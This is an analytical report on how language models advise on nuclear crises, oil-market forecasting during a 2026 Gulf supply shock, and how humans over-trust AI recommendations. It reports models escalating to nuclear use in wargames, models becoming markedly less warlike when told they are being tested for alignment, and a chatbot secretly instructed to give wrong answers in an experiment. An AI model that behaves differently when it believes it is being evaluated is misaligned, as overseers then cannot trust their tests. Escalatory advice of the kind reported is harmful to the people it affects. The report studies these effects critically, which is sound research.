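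But Payne acknowledges that time pressure wasn't the only difference. He didn't run the same scenario with and without a deadline, and the deadline scenarios were also more desperate. In one, the model read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." Gemini chose full nuclear war after that briefing, so it was to some extent doing as it was told. The better evidence for a deadline effect comes from a more mundane contest over mining rights that expire after 15 turns. Its briefing doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 still reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher in both of its deadline games there.

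In more than 600 choices, no model made a concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest option the models chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they reason as if any concession would ruin a reputation.

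A model that never conceded may simply have been playing well under the game's rules. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and a lead of five points won the game. Several briefings also warned that backing down would drive away allies or invite challenges around the world. Real governments can trade small concessions, but the scoring gave no credit for such bargains.

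All three models played under the same rules, so the rules can't fully explain their behavior. Claude never went to full nuclear war in 14 seats. GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended games even while it was visibly losing. These differences are the sounder part of Payne's results. He describes them as personalities, but 14 seats per model is little evidence for that, and he says 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

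### The official who asks once

Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, asked models many short questions, roughly the reverse of Payne's approach. Two international relations specialists wrote their benchmark's 151 scenarios. In 76, a nuclear-armed state has to decide how far to escalate. The others deal with arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to acquire nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which state the model advises and adding sentences to the briefing. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

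In an escalation question, the model picks one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Jensen and colleagues call the share of answers that choose either nuclear option the nuclear-option rate. It ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model recommended using nuclear force in under 2 per cent of cases.

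The results don't support a single score for how hawkish a model is. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Claude was among the mildest models in a crisis, yet it rejected cooperation on arms control more often than five of the other seven. All eight models almost always advised against a state seeking its own nuclear weapons. A ministry that tests a model on crises therefore learns little about the advice it will get in a treaty negotiation.

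Individual models also often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, with rates from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. Some differences were minor, such as recommending a threat of conventional force in one run and its use in the next. But on 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, though only the order of the options had changed.

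The official at the ministry normally sees one answer, with a tidy rationale attached. Take a question on which a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five:

- An official who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of never seeing that recommendation.
- Two officials who ask separately will get different advice, one nuclear and one not, 32 per cent of the time.
- An official who would like support for a nuclear threat, and who asks up to five times until it appears, will get it 67 per cent of the time.

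None of the three officials can tell from their answer that the next answer might differ. The third is perhaps the most worrying, because she can truthfully tell her minister that the system recommended it.

Human advisers also disagree, and Jensen and colleagues have no figures on how often experts would give the same answer twice. But a minister with two advisers knows when their opinions differ, and would want to know why if one of them changed his advice overnight without new information. A minister who consults a model may never find out that it gave a different answer the day before.

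Agreement between runs is only partly reassuring. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in ten, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of the five runs will include it, and the model will then look perfectly consistent. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, recommended nuclear use most often. Part of the inconsistency comes from temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. The benchmark used a fairly high temperature. A lower one would make the answers more repeatable, including the bad ones.

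### What a few words in the prompt can do

Changing the country had a larger effect than any of the benchmark's extra sentences. In otherwise identical situations, the models recommended a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time on average when advising North Korea, 20 per cent when advising Pakistan and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. This isn't necessarily a bias, because Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and good advice to Pakistan might take account of that. In a sample of answers the researchers read, a quarter of those written for China referred to its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

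*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), an earlier study also led by Jensen, found a tilt in nearly the opposite direction, with models often recommending less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Both results can be right, since the earlier benchmark covered older models and questions about force in general. But an official can't correct for the tilt with a rule of thumb such as "models recommend less escalation for China", because it depends on the question. If the same tendency appears when an intelligence analyst asks what North Korea will do next, which neither benchmark tested, the forecast would make North Korea look readier for nuclear war than the facts suggest.

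The extra sentences described the state's survival as at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. They increased the nuclear-option rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT and GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. These shifts are modest, but one would expect to find similar sentences in a real briefing when a crisis is going badly.

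Elbaum and Panter responded to the alarm over the 2024 studies by asking whether wording can push a model away from force as well as towards it. They reran the game by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tested changes that any user could make without technical training. The scores in their table are averages per nation over ten runs, and a higher score means more escalation.

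| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | not given | 8% |
| An instruction to weigh objectives against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The last instruction also reduced nuclear actions to zero, though there had been only about six in the ten original games. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They argue that officials will use the models anyway, so it is more useful to show them how to do so well.

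The experiment shows that the escalation in the earlier game was not a fixed property of the model. But it is weak evidence for the wider conclusion, because Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They describe it as a hard test because developers had given the model little safety training, but that may also have made it unusually easy to steer. Even with the most effective instruction, the nations were more hostile at the end of the two weeks than at the start.

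In the table, telling the model what researchers know about escalation, which is closest to what a well-educated staff officer would add, had almost no effect on escalation. Telling it to think about de-escalation reduced escalation a lot, but that comes close to asking for the desired answer. The study also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was very restrained and lost every game it played against other models, so a low escalation score doesn't show that a model gives good advice.

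Adding a single sentence to a prompt can greatly change the answers of much newer models too. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war as a country's leader, on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt described the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost, each as either high or low. The average answer was 20.7. When Chupilkin put the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" before the same prompt, the average fell to 7.3. All 20 models became less willing, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, fell from 27 to almost zero.

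The reasons behind the answers also shifted. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths mattered most for 12 with it. Most of this change came from the models giving less weight to success and public support, as the weight on civilian deaths did not reliably increase.

Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were hiding anything, and the experiment can't show that they were. But if a buyer's prompt reveals that it is a test of the model's values, the model will probably look more peaceful in the test than it will be in use. The result also bears on Elbaum and Panter's remedy. The supplier or an IT department usually writes the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. One line in those instructions could make the advice much more or less warlike, and the diplomat who reads the advice may never see that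 line.

### From an invented crisis to real advice

The usual objection to these studies is that nobody plans to let a language model run a nuclear crisis. Payne agrees, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. The models in his game and in Chupilkin's experiment played the leader, but a ministry would want an adviser. A good adviser can recommend an action, list the arguments against it and ask for more information, whereas a model in a game has to choose a move.

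Multiple-choice questions have a similar weakness, which Jensen and colleagues tried to measure. They repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. All 14 of those proposed cooperation on certain conditions, where the original question had allowed only a yes or a no, so some of the apparent hostility to arms control came from the yes-or-no format. The escalation results held up better. The models' own proposals mostly combined the listed options or added conditions to one of them, and only one proposal in the whole sample had a nuclear element.

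The same kind of model can also look quite different in another game. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including ChatGPT 5.2, the same briefings and menus from four crisis exercises that American universities had run with groups of business students, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Middle East. The menus offered economic, political and security measures, and no rule gave territory to the more forceful side. The models justified their choices mostly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and said little about beating an opponent. Another language model classified most of these justifications, so the exact shares deserve some caution. But the findings are hard to reconcile with a fixed preference for escalation, and they support the suspicion that Payne's scoring strongly influenced his results.

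The models made the same choice as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of cases in the first round, but in only 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each menu had between three and six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students' choice about 17 to 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models agreed with the students no more often than chance. Students aren't foreign ministers and may have chosen badly, but an official who expected a model to think roughly as people do would have been wrong by that round.

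Findings about specific models also date quickly. Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models shortly, and by September 2026 Chupilkin was already testing their successors. The findings on GPT-5.2 may not hold for any model that a ministry buys next year. This turnover makes old reassurances, including Elbaum and Panter's, as unreliable as old warnings. A government's own version, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently again.

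These objections weaken some findings more than others. How often a model recommends nuclear threats in an invented crisis is a poor guide to how often it would do so in a real one, because the briefing, the options and the model will all be different. The instability is harder to dismiss. If a model changes its advice when someone repeats the question or reorders the options, that is a fault even if the test crisis is unrealistic. A real crisis would add long and contradictory briefings, which seem unlikely to make the advice more consistent.

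### Officials with and without a model's advice

These findings concern what models recommend, but for oversight it matters more whether the recommendations change what people do. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of officials the same crisis, letting only one group consult a model, and comparing their decisions. Published experiments of this kind on foreign policy seem to be missing, or at least very hard to find. The CFPD benchmark paper called for research on people and models deciding together in March 2025, and Jensen and colleagues still listed it as future work in August 2026. Lamparth and colleagues and Solopova and colleagues did involve people, but compared them with models instead of having the two work together, as they would in a ministry.

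An experienced diplomat might dismiss a recommendation to threaten nuclear force and be unaffected by it. Or she might reject it but settle on a naval blockade, which she would have thought reckless an hour earlier but which seems moderate compared with a nuclear threat. Jensen and colleagues worry about a slower version of this effect, in which tools that recommend nuclear threats so readily help make them seem normal. Studies of automation in other fields give some idea of how people respond to wrong advice, but decisions in those fields can usually be checked against a right answer.

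Experiments to test whether a model's advice helps policymakers are hard to design, mainly because foreign policy often has no known right answer to check the advice against. Governments pursue several aims at once, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Pozniak and Sania propose breaking the work into smaller tasks that researchers can evaluate, and leaving people to combine the results. For instance, an evaluator could establish whether a summary of 200 cables left out the one in which the other side offered to talk. Whether the government should have accepted the offer would remain a matter of judgement, and the government would still have no way to test whether the model's advice on that question helps.

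## How models are used in commodity markets during a supply crisis

An oil trader would be as interested as a navy in the tanker that switched off its transponder in the analyst's summary, because its cargo may never arrive or may get through unseen. Unlike a diplomat, the trader also finds out fairly soon whether a forecast was right, because oil has a new price every day. So far there is hardly any evidence of what frontier models did for anyone's trades during the war, although one would expect commodity markets to offer the best evidence of how well such models forecast a crisis. The available sources are sales demonstrations, conference remarks and a few academic studies.

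### The Hormuz disruption

Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz, roughly a fifth of world consumption. By 12 March 2026 the flow had almost stopped, and Gulf producers with full storage tanks had cut output by at least 10 million barrels a day. These figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises industrialised countries, as reported in Schuler's *IEA Warns* (2026). Flows recovered to 7.6 million barrels a day in August, according to Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026), and to 10.9 million in September. By November the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of supply.

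The price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose to nearly $120 a barrel in the first two weeks and then dropped to about $92. It reached $126 at the end of April. In mid-November, with attacks on tankers continuing, it was about $96, according to The National's *Oil market to return to surplus for first time* (2026).

On 11 March the IEA's members agreed to release a record 400 million barrels from emergency stocks. The American share was 172 million barrels over about 120 days, or 1.4 million a day, enough to replace a seventh of the output Gulf producers had cut. *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On* (Schuler, 2026) reports that about 330 million barrels had reached the market by mid-October.

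### From ship signals to a scenario

Forecasting oil supply starts with finding out where the oil is. Tracking companies follow tankers largely by their transponders, but Reuters' *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* reports that many crews now turn them off when crossing Hormuz to avoid attack. A model that relies on those signals alone would undercount the oil leaving the Gulf. Satellite pictures can fill part of the gap, but they don't show who has bought the cargo. Even the IEA had to revise its October forecast of a shortage in the last quarter of the year, and a month later it expected a surplus of 1.7 million barrels a day.

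News poses a different problem because there is too much of it. For *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, a study of how models forecast the war, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) collected 1,787 articles up to 6 March. They gave the models the newest articles first, with at most 2,000 characters from each, up to a total of 480,000 characters. At 2,000 characters each, only about 240 articles would fit. The models could easily miss a refinery that was hit in the first week and was still shut.

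A language model can turn each news article into a record with a date, a place and an estimate of lost barrels. If ten newspapers report the same attack, a system that doesn't merge duplicates will record ten attacks. Economists have traditionally measured geopolitical risk more crudely, by counting articles that contain certain words. A language model should be better at distinguishing a threat of war from a general's obituary, but good evidence that this improves oil forecasts is hard to find.

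Another approach looks for events in the prices themselves. *A convolutional framework for detecting event-driven dynamics in energy price series* (2026) applies a pattern classifier, which is not a language model, to six energy prices from February to July 2026. The classifier labelled most of the Brent readings "geopolitical". According to the paper, this result neither measures accuracy nor proves that the war caused each movement. Because the label is derived from the prices, a trader who took it as independent confirmation of a war effect would count the same price jump twice.

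Next, someone has to turn the records into scenarios. The most detailed public example is a university prototype described in *Agentic AI orchestration of heterogeneous economic models for rapid, multi-scenario analysis* (Golden, Indelicato and colleagues, 2026). It uses a language model to connect economic models of oil, gas, shipping, water and the wider economy, which different research groups had written in incompatible formats. The language model writes a story for each of five scenarios, from a short closure to the destruction of major Gulf infrastructure. It extracts numbers from each story, such as the length of the closure, and feeds them to the economic models, sixteen of which ran in the demonstration. It then writes up the results. An analyst has to approve the stories, the extracted numbers and the final report.

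Golden and colleagues require every figure in the report to come from a run of an economic model, which the analyst can trace, and not from the language model. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover the inputs, which come largely from a story that the language model wrote. If 10 million barrels a day stay off the market for 60 days in the story instead of 30, the economic models will calculate the effects of losing another 300 million barrels, three-quarters of the record stock release. Golden and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured whether the language model skews the inputs in one direction.

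Approving the inputs therefore matters most, but the analyst may have little time to do it. With the faster language models, a complete weekly update took seven to nine minutes. If that includes the three approvals, the analyst had at most three minutes on average for each. Otherwise, an update takes longer than the reported time, and how much longer depends on how carefully the analyst reads.

Some errors are easy to catch. One economic model put the effect of a short closure on world GDP at −15.7 per cent. The system flagged the figure, and a rerun gave −0.157 per cent. The two differ by a factor of exactly 100, probably because someone or something confused a percentage with a fraction. A figure that was wrong by a factor of 1.5 would look much more plausible.

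The oil price rose most, by 60.5 per cent, in the scenario with a long closure and no wider escalation, and least, by 48.4 per cent, when the fighting also destroyed oil terminals. Golden and colleagues present this as something an analyst would miss by studying one scenario at a time, but it could also be an artefact. The same oil model produced both figures, so the difference presumably comes from the inputs. Most of the economic models ran as simplified formulas, and Golden and colleagues call the results order-of-magnitude readings.

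An airline deciding how much fuel to buy in advance needs to know how likely $150 oil is, because buying protection against an unlikely price is expensive. Five scenarios without probabilities are not enough for this, but conventional statistics can supply the probabilities. *Fueling Inflation Risks* (2026) uses an econometric model and the information available at the end of February to assign probabilities across the full range of outcomes for a rapid run-down of oil stocks. Those probabilities may be wrong, but the airline can later compare them with what happened.

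### Who uses these tools, and who sells them

Trading houses have been interested in AI for years. In 2024 Russell Hardy, the chief executive of Vitol, the world's biggest oil trader, called the competition "an arms race" and said the houses wanted AI to make their business more efficient and give them an edge in trading (Wilson and Moore, 2024, *Commodity traders bet on big data and AI*). But in 2026 Gary Pedersen, who runs the rival house Gunvor, credited his staff's experience and plenty of cash for how his firm had handled the war (Reuters, *Les principaux traders parlent des marchés au sommet du FT Commodities*). This doesn't show that Gunvor managed without AI, because a house with a profitable model has good reason not to disclose it.

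The Geneva company Sparta Commodities demonstrated its new tool, Leonidas AI, to the Reuters columnist Clyde Russell. When asked about a possible American ban on diesel exports, the tool took seconds to predict price changes and propose five trades, ranked by conviction. Russell writes in *Les défis de l'IA bousculent la vieille garde du négoce de carburants* that an experienced analyst would have needed much longer, but that it is too early to know whether the recommendations are good.

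The consultancy McKinsey claims that leading commodity traders have raised profitability by two to five percentage points, according to FarmingUK's *AI and volatility set to reshape global agriculture trading, analysis warns*. The figure combines the effects of advanced analytics and "operational improvements", so AI's contribution can't be separated out from it. McKinsey also has a financial interest in the claim, because it earns money from firms that want to modernise.

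Banks are further along in currency trading, where they use Claude and similar models to build tools that answer clients' requests for prices (Parsons 2026, *Next-gen FX*). Human traders consider agents that trade on their own a long way off, because an agent might go rogue and because clients value relationships (St. Clair 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). These traders have an interest in saying so, but the risk of an agent going rogue is a serious concern.

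There is even less evidence from governments. No public account seems to link a language model to the decision to release emergency stocks or to the choice of how much diesel to include. Ministries may well use such models to summarise the news, but that is a guess.

### Why a good record on past crises proves little

Investors can backtest a forecasting model by giving it the news from a past crisis and asking it to predict what happened next. This test can fail badly with a language model, because the training data probably include the answer. A model asked in 2026 to forecast oil prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine was trained on thousands of articles about how those prices moved.

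Suppose a model is always right about events it memorised in training and right 60 per cent of the time about other events. If it memorised half the events in a test, it will score 80 per cent, but its accuracy in the next crisis will be only 60 per cent. Li and colleagues cite earlier research which found that telling a model to answer as if the outcome were unknown doesn't reliably help. Removing the original articles from the training data isn't enough either, since paraphrases and translations can still reveal the outcome.

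Li and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using the Iran war, which began after their five models had finished training. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave the models only news published before each moment, and asked 42 questions about what would happen. The score was one minus the average distance between the model's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The models averaged 0.79 on economic questions and 0.67 on political signalling.

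These figures are less impressive than they look. The economic score is based on nine questions, and some were easy, such as whether gas prices would rise significantly after Qatar had halted production. If eight of the nine events happened, a forecaster who read no news and answered "90 per cent" every time would score 0.81. None of the questions required a price forecast, and a trader who correctly predicts the direction of a price move can still lose a lot of money by misjudging its size.

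The score also rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who answers "70 per cent" will score 0.58 on average, while one who answers "100 per cent" will average 0.70. Li and colleagues note that bold answers can inflate the scores and warn against using them to rank models.

Hindsight can also enter through the questions. Li and colleagues selected the turning points after they had happened. One question, set on the day before the strikes, mentions "Operation Epic Fury", the name of the American operation that launched them. This may have given the model a rather strong hint.

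One forecast in the study was quite good. By 6 March the models broadly expected a fragile pause in the fighting within four to eight weeks, and a ceasefire came on 7 April. But the strait stayed closed, with more than 800 ships stranded, and Brent reached its $126 peak three weeks after the ceasefire. A trader who sold oil in anticipation of the ceasefire could have lost heavily.

### Ten forecasts, one mistake

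Averaging several forecasts normally helps, because the forecasters' mistakes partly cancel. It helps less when they make the same mistakes. If *n* forecasters have equal error variance and the correlation between any two of their errors is *ρ*, the ratio of the average's error variance to a single forecaster's is 1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *ρ*.

If ten forecasters have equal error variance and their errors are independent, the error variance of their average forecast is 10 per cent of a single forecaster's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent. Adding more forecasters hardly helps, since the figure cannot fall below 80 per cent at that correlation.

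Suppose each forecaster's error in predicting the oil price has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $20.

| Correlation of errors | Typical spread of the ten forecasts | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $6 |
| 0.8 | $9 | $18 |

The average of the second group's forecasts is about three times as far from the truth as the average of the first group's, which vary much more. An official who sees the second group will probably still feel reassured, because its forecasts are so close together.

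Forecasts can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy. Golden and colleagues report that in one of their scenarios, four economic models gave an oil price rise of exactly 58.3 per cent because the system had passed the figure from one to another. They also ran the system with different language models, and all four versions that worked gave much the same account of the crisis. This offers only limited reassurance, since all four used the same news and the same economic models. Just before the war began, all five models in the study by Li and colleagues forecast a fairly quick and clean resolution, so comparing their answers would not have exposed the mistake.

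The International Monetary Fund warned in October 2024 that AI could make markets more volatile under stress, especially if many trading models respond to a shock in the same way. The Bank of England raised a similar concern in April 2025 about firms taking increasingly correlated positions. Neither claimed that this had already caused a crisis.

Users with different aims can still lose money together if they rely on the same wrong forecast. Russell expects their different aims to limit the danger. A refiner may want to fix a price for its diesel in advance, while a trader may be happy to bet on a rise, so the same tool should give them different advice. But if the tool wrongly predicts a rise, the refiner will put off fixing its price and the trader will buy, and both will lose money when the price falls.

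### What the market's safety controls catch

Exchanges and regulators have spent years building controls for trading software, partly because of spectacular accidents. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent out a flood of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. There are four main kinds of control:

- Pre-trade limits block an order that is too large or too far from the current price.
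- A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders at once. European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have one.
- An exchange can halt trading when a price moves too far too fast.
- Model-risk rules make banks test the models they rely on. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance called for testers who had not built the model.

The first two work well against software that behaves like Knight's, but much less well against an ordinary order based on a false belief. If a language model mistakes an old video of a burning terminal for a new attack and a trader buys oil on its advice, the order will be of normal size and at the market price, so no limit will stop it. Limits also apply to each firm separately. Fifty firms that each buy 2,000 futures contracts of 1,000 barrels may all be within their limits, yet together they buy 100 million barrels, about five days of pre-war traffic through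 Hormuz.

Price moves trigger trading halts whether or not the news behind them is true. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. American shares fell by about 1 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly once people learned that the report was false. The fall was too small to trigger the market-wide halt, which begins at 7 per cent. People could disprove the report quickly because reporters could see that the White House was undamaged, whereas checking a report of a damaged pumping station in the Gulf could take days.

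Model-risk rules come closest to addressing the problem, but they apply to banks, not to trading houses such as Vitol and Gunvor. Even a bank would struggle to test a language model on past crises, for the reasons above. Controls at exchanges don't cover a cargo of diesel sold by telephone.

If a ministry releases emergency oil because of a bad forecast, it can stop further sales, but it would have to buy back the barrels it has already sold, perhaps at a higher price. At the end of September, the world's observed oil stocks were 509 million barrels below their pre-war level, which left less oil to draw on if the next forecast was also wrong.

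## Why human approval can miss a wrong recommendation

An exchange can block an oversized order even if nobody at the trading firm has noticed the mistake. Targeting and crisis advice have fewer such automatic limits, so much depends on the person who approves the system's proposal. That person may approve a wrong proposal because she trusts the system too much, has too little time, or sees only the data that misled the system.

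Suppose the three launchers on the northern shore are decoys, and the system recommends a strike on them. An analyst who trusts the system too much approves the strike without opening the satellite picture, and one who is short of time approves it after looking at the picture for five seconds. A suspicious analyst with plenty of time may study the picture for an hour and still approve the strike, because the decoys look exactly like launchers from above. An inspector can't tell from a record of approvals which of these failures occurred, although each needs a different remedy.

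### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

The most direct evidence on how far soldiers trust such advice comes from West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had also attended university. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or an enemy by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds they played ten real ones, with ten or seven seconds for each answer. In most rounds they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

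Kahn and colleagues give two pairs of figures for how often people followed the AI's wrong advice. Both pairs cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which the participant switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
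| Adjusted probability when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The lower percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The higher ones cover only rounds with wrong advice, and adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The two pairs are consistent. If the AI was wrong in half of the rounds, cadets followed its wrong advice in 20 of 258 such rounds (7.8 per cent) and civilians in 143 of 796 (18 per cent), before any adjustment. The higher figures are more useful to a commander who wants to know how often a reviewer will accept a wrong recommendation.

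Even those figures probably understate how persuasive the wrong advice was. Some participants had already chosen the wrong answer, so the AI only confirmed it, and the count leaves them out. During practice, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally accurate, wrong advice led cadets to abandon a right answer about 10 per cent of the time and civilians about 35 per cent.

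The cadets' advantage over the civilians remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. Without that adjustment, it might only have reflected greater skill at the task, because the civilians' practice score was barely better than chance and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The comparison is also weakened by its dates, since the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when chatbots were far more familiar.

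The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants always received advice before they could correct an answer. It therefore does not show how often a cadet would have noticed the small boat laying mines, which the analyst's summary left out.

### What the 45 per cent for algorithm aversion counts

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice, occurred in about 45 per cent of rounds in both groups, which would make it far more common than automation bias. But the figure almost certainly includes many rounds in which participants rejected nothing, because it appears to count every round in which the AI was right and the participant kept the same answer, even if that answer was already right.

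The totals support this reading. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, there should be about 519 easier rounds with advice. The study has 516, so its total can't be limited to rounds in which the AI and the cadet disagreed. The AI was presumably right in about 258 of them, and cadets kept their answer in 229 of those. If 77 per cent of their first answers were right, the cadet already agreed with the AI in about 199 of the 229, which leaves about 30 in which the cadet rejected correct advice.

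That would still be a lot, because cadets would have needed the correction in only about 59 rounds and refused it in half of them. But the estimate depends heavily on how many first answers were right. If 85 per cent were, only about ten refusals remain. The published figures therefore do not show how common algorithm aversion was among the cadets, or whether they were as prone to it as the civilians.

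The civilians came from a larger experiment with about 9,000 adults, which was published in a journal in 2024. In the preprint, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) estimate how often people changed their answer after advice from an AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI did so 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while a lot makes them more discerning.

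This may be right, but the percentages include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a person who often changes her answer may be gullible or may be good at accepting corrections. Participants who had done badly in practice provide better support. Among those who knew little about AI, only about half of the changes were improvements, roughly what blind switching would produce. Among those who knew the most, nearly 70 per cent were. However, few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

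### A chatbot that gives wrong answers on purpose

A language model usually gives reasons for its advice, whereas identifying an aircraft takes only a glance. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people respond to such advice by giving them seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and to give confident wrong answers to others.

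In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the questions. When it was wrong, those who had consulted it gave its answer 79.8 per cent of the time. Having the chatbot raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a machine's judgement as one's own without examining it. In an account by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, where the person still does the reasoning.

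The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that people are four times as gullible with a chatbot as the civilians were with the aircraft adviser. The 79.8 per cent covers only people who chose to ask the chatbot for help, and many of them would have given the same wrong answer anyway, since people without the chatbot got 54 per cent of the questions wrong. Across all participants with access to the chatbot, including those who didn't use it, its wrong answers reduced accuracy from 46 to 32 per cent, which is a serious loss but a much smaller effect than the 79.8 per cent suggests.

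The experiments also differed in when participants saw the advice. In the West Point experiment, participants committed to an answer before they saw it, so following it meant changing their minds. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before they had formed any view. An analyst who starts her shift with a finished summary and three options is in much the same position.

People may also become less willing to say that they don't know yet, which may be the most useful thing an analyst can tell the watch officer during a crisis. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a later experiment with a model that was usually wrong. Only 3 per cent of people admitted ignorance when they had AI advice, compared with 44 per cent without it. Accuracy was 9 per cent with AI and 27 per cent without.

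### What happens when time runs out

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per question and others as long as they liked. Participants with the time limit followed the chatbot's wrong answers 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent for those without one. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the deadline changed how well people distinguished right from wrong advice.

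On questions without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent. Shaw and Nave also pooled all their experiments to examine how people responded when they consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer. Under the time limit, the share who rejected that answer and found the right one fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2 per cent. The share who rejected it but still got the question wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8 per cent. People under the time limit may also have followed wrong answers somewhat more often, though the statistical evidence for this is weak.

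A hurried analyst may therefore sense that something is wrong with the proposed strike, reject it, and choose another option that is also wrong. More time would help her work out why the launchers look odd, but it wouldn't be enough. About three-quarters of the people without a deadline also followed the chatbot's wrong answers.

### The dispute over Lavender

The argument about Lavender, Israel's system for marking suspected militants, also centres on review time. In April 2024, +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, reported that one source spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence, according to the summary in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024).

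The Israeli military replied that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* presents this reply alongside an earlier Middle East Eye report, in which an Israeli intelligence officer called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all". Kahn and colleagues think the claim that officers had only seconds for review was probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. They mention this only in a footnote and give no review times of their own.

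The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military describes the required procedure and the source describes his or her own practice. Practice may have varied between units and changed during the war, and someone else could have done hours of work before the final 20-second check. Without a log of the reviews, outsiders can't tell how common such short checks were.

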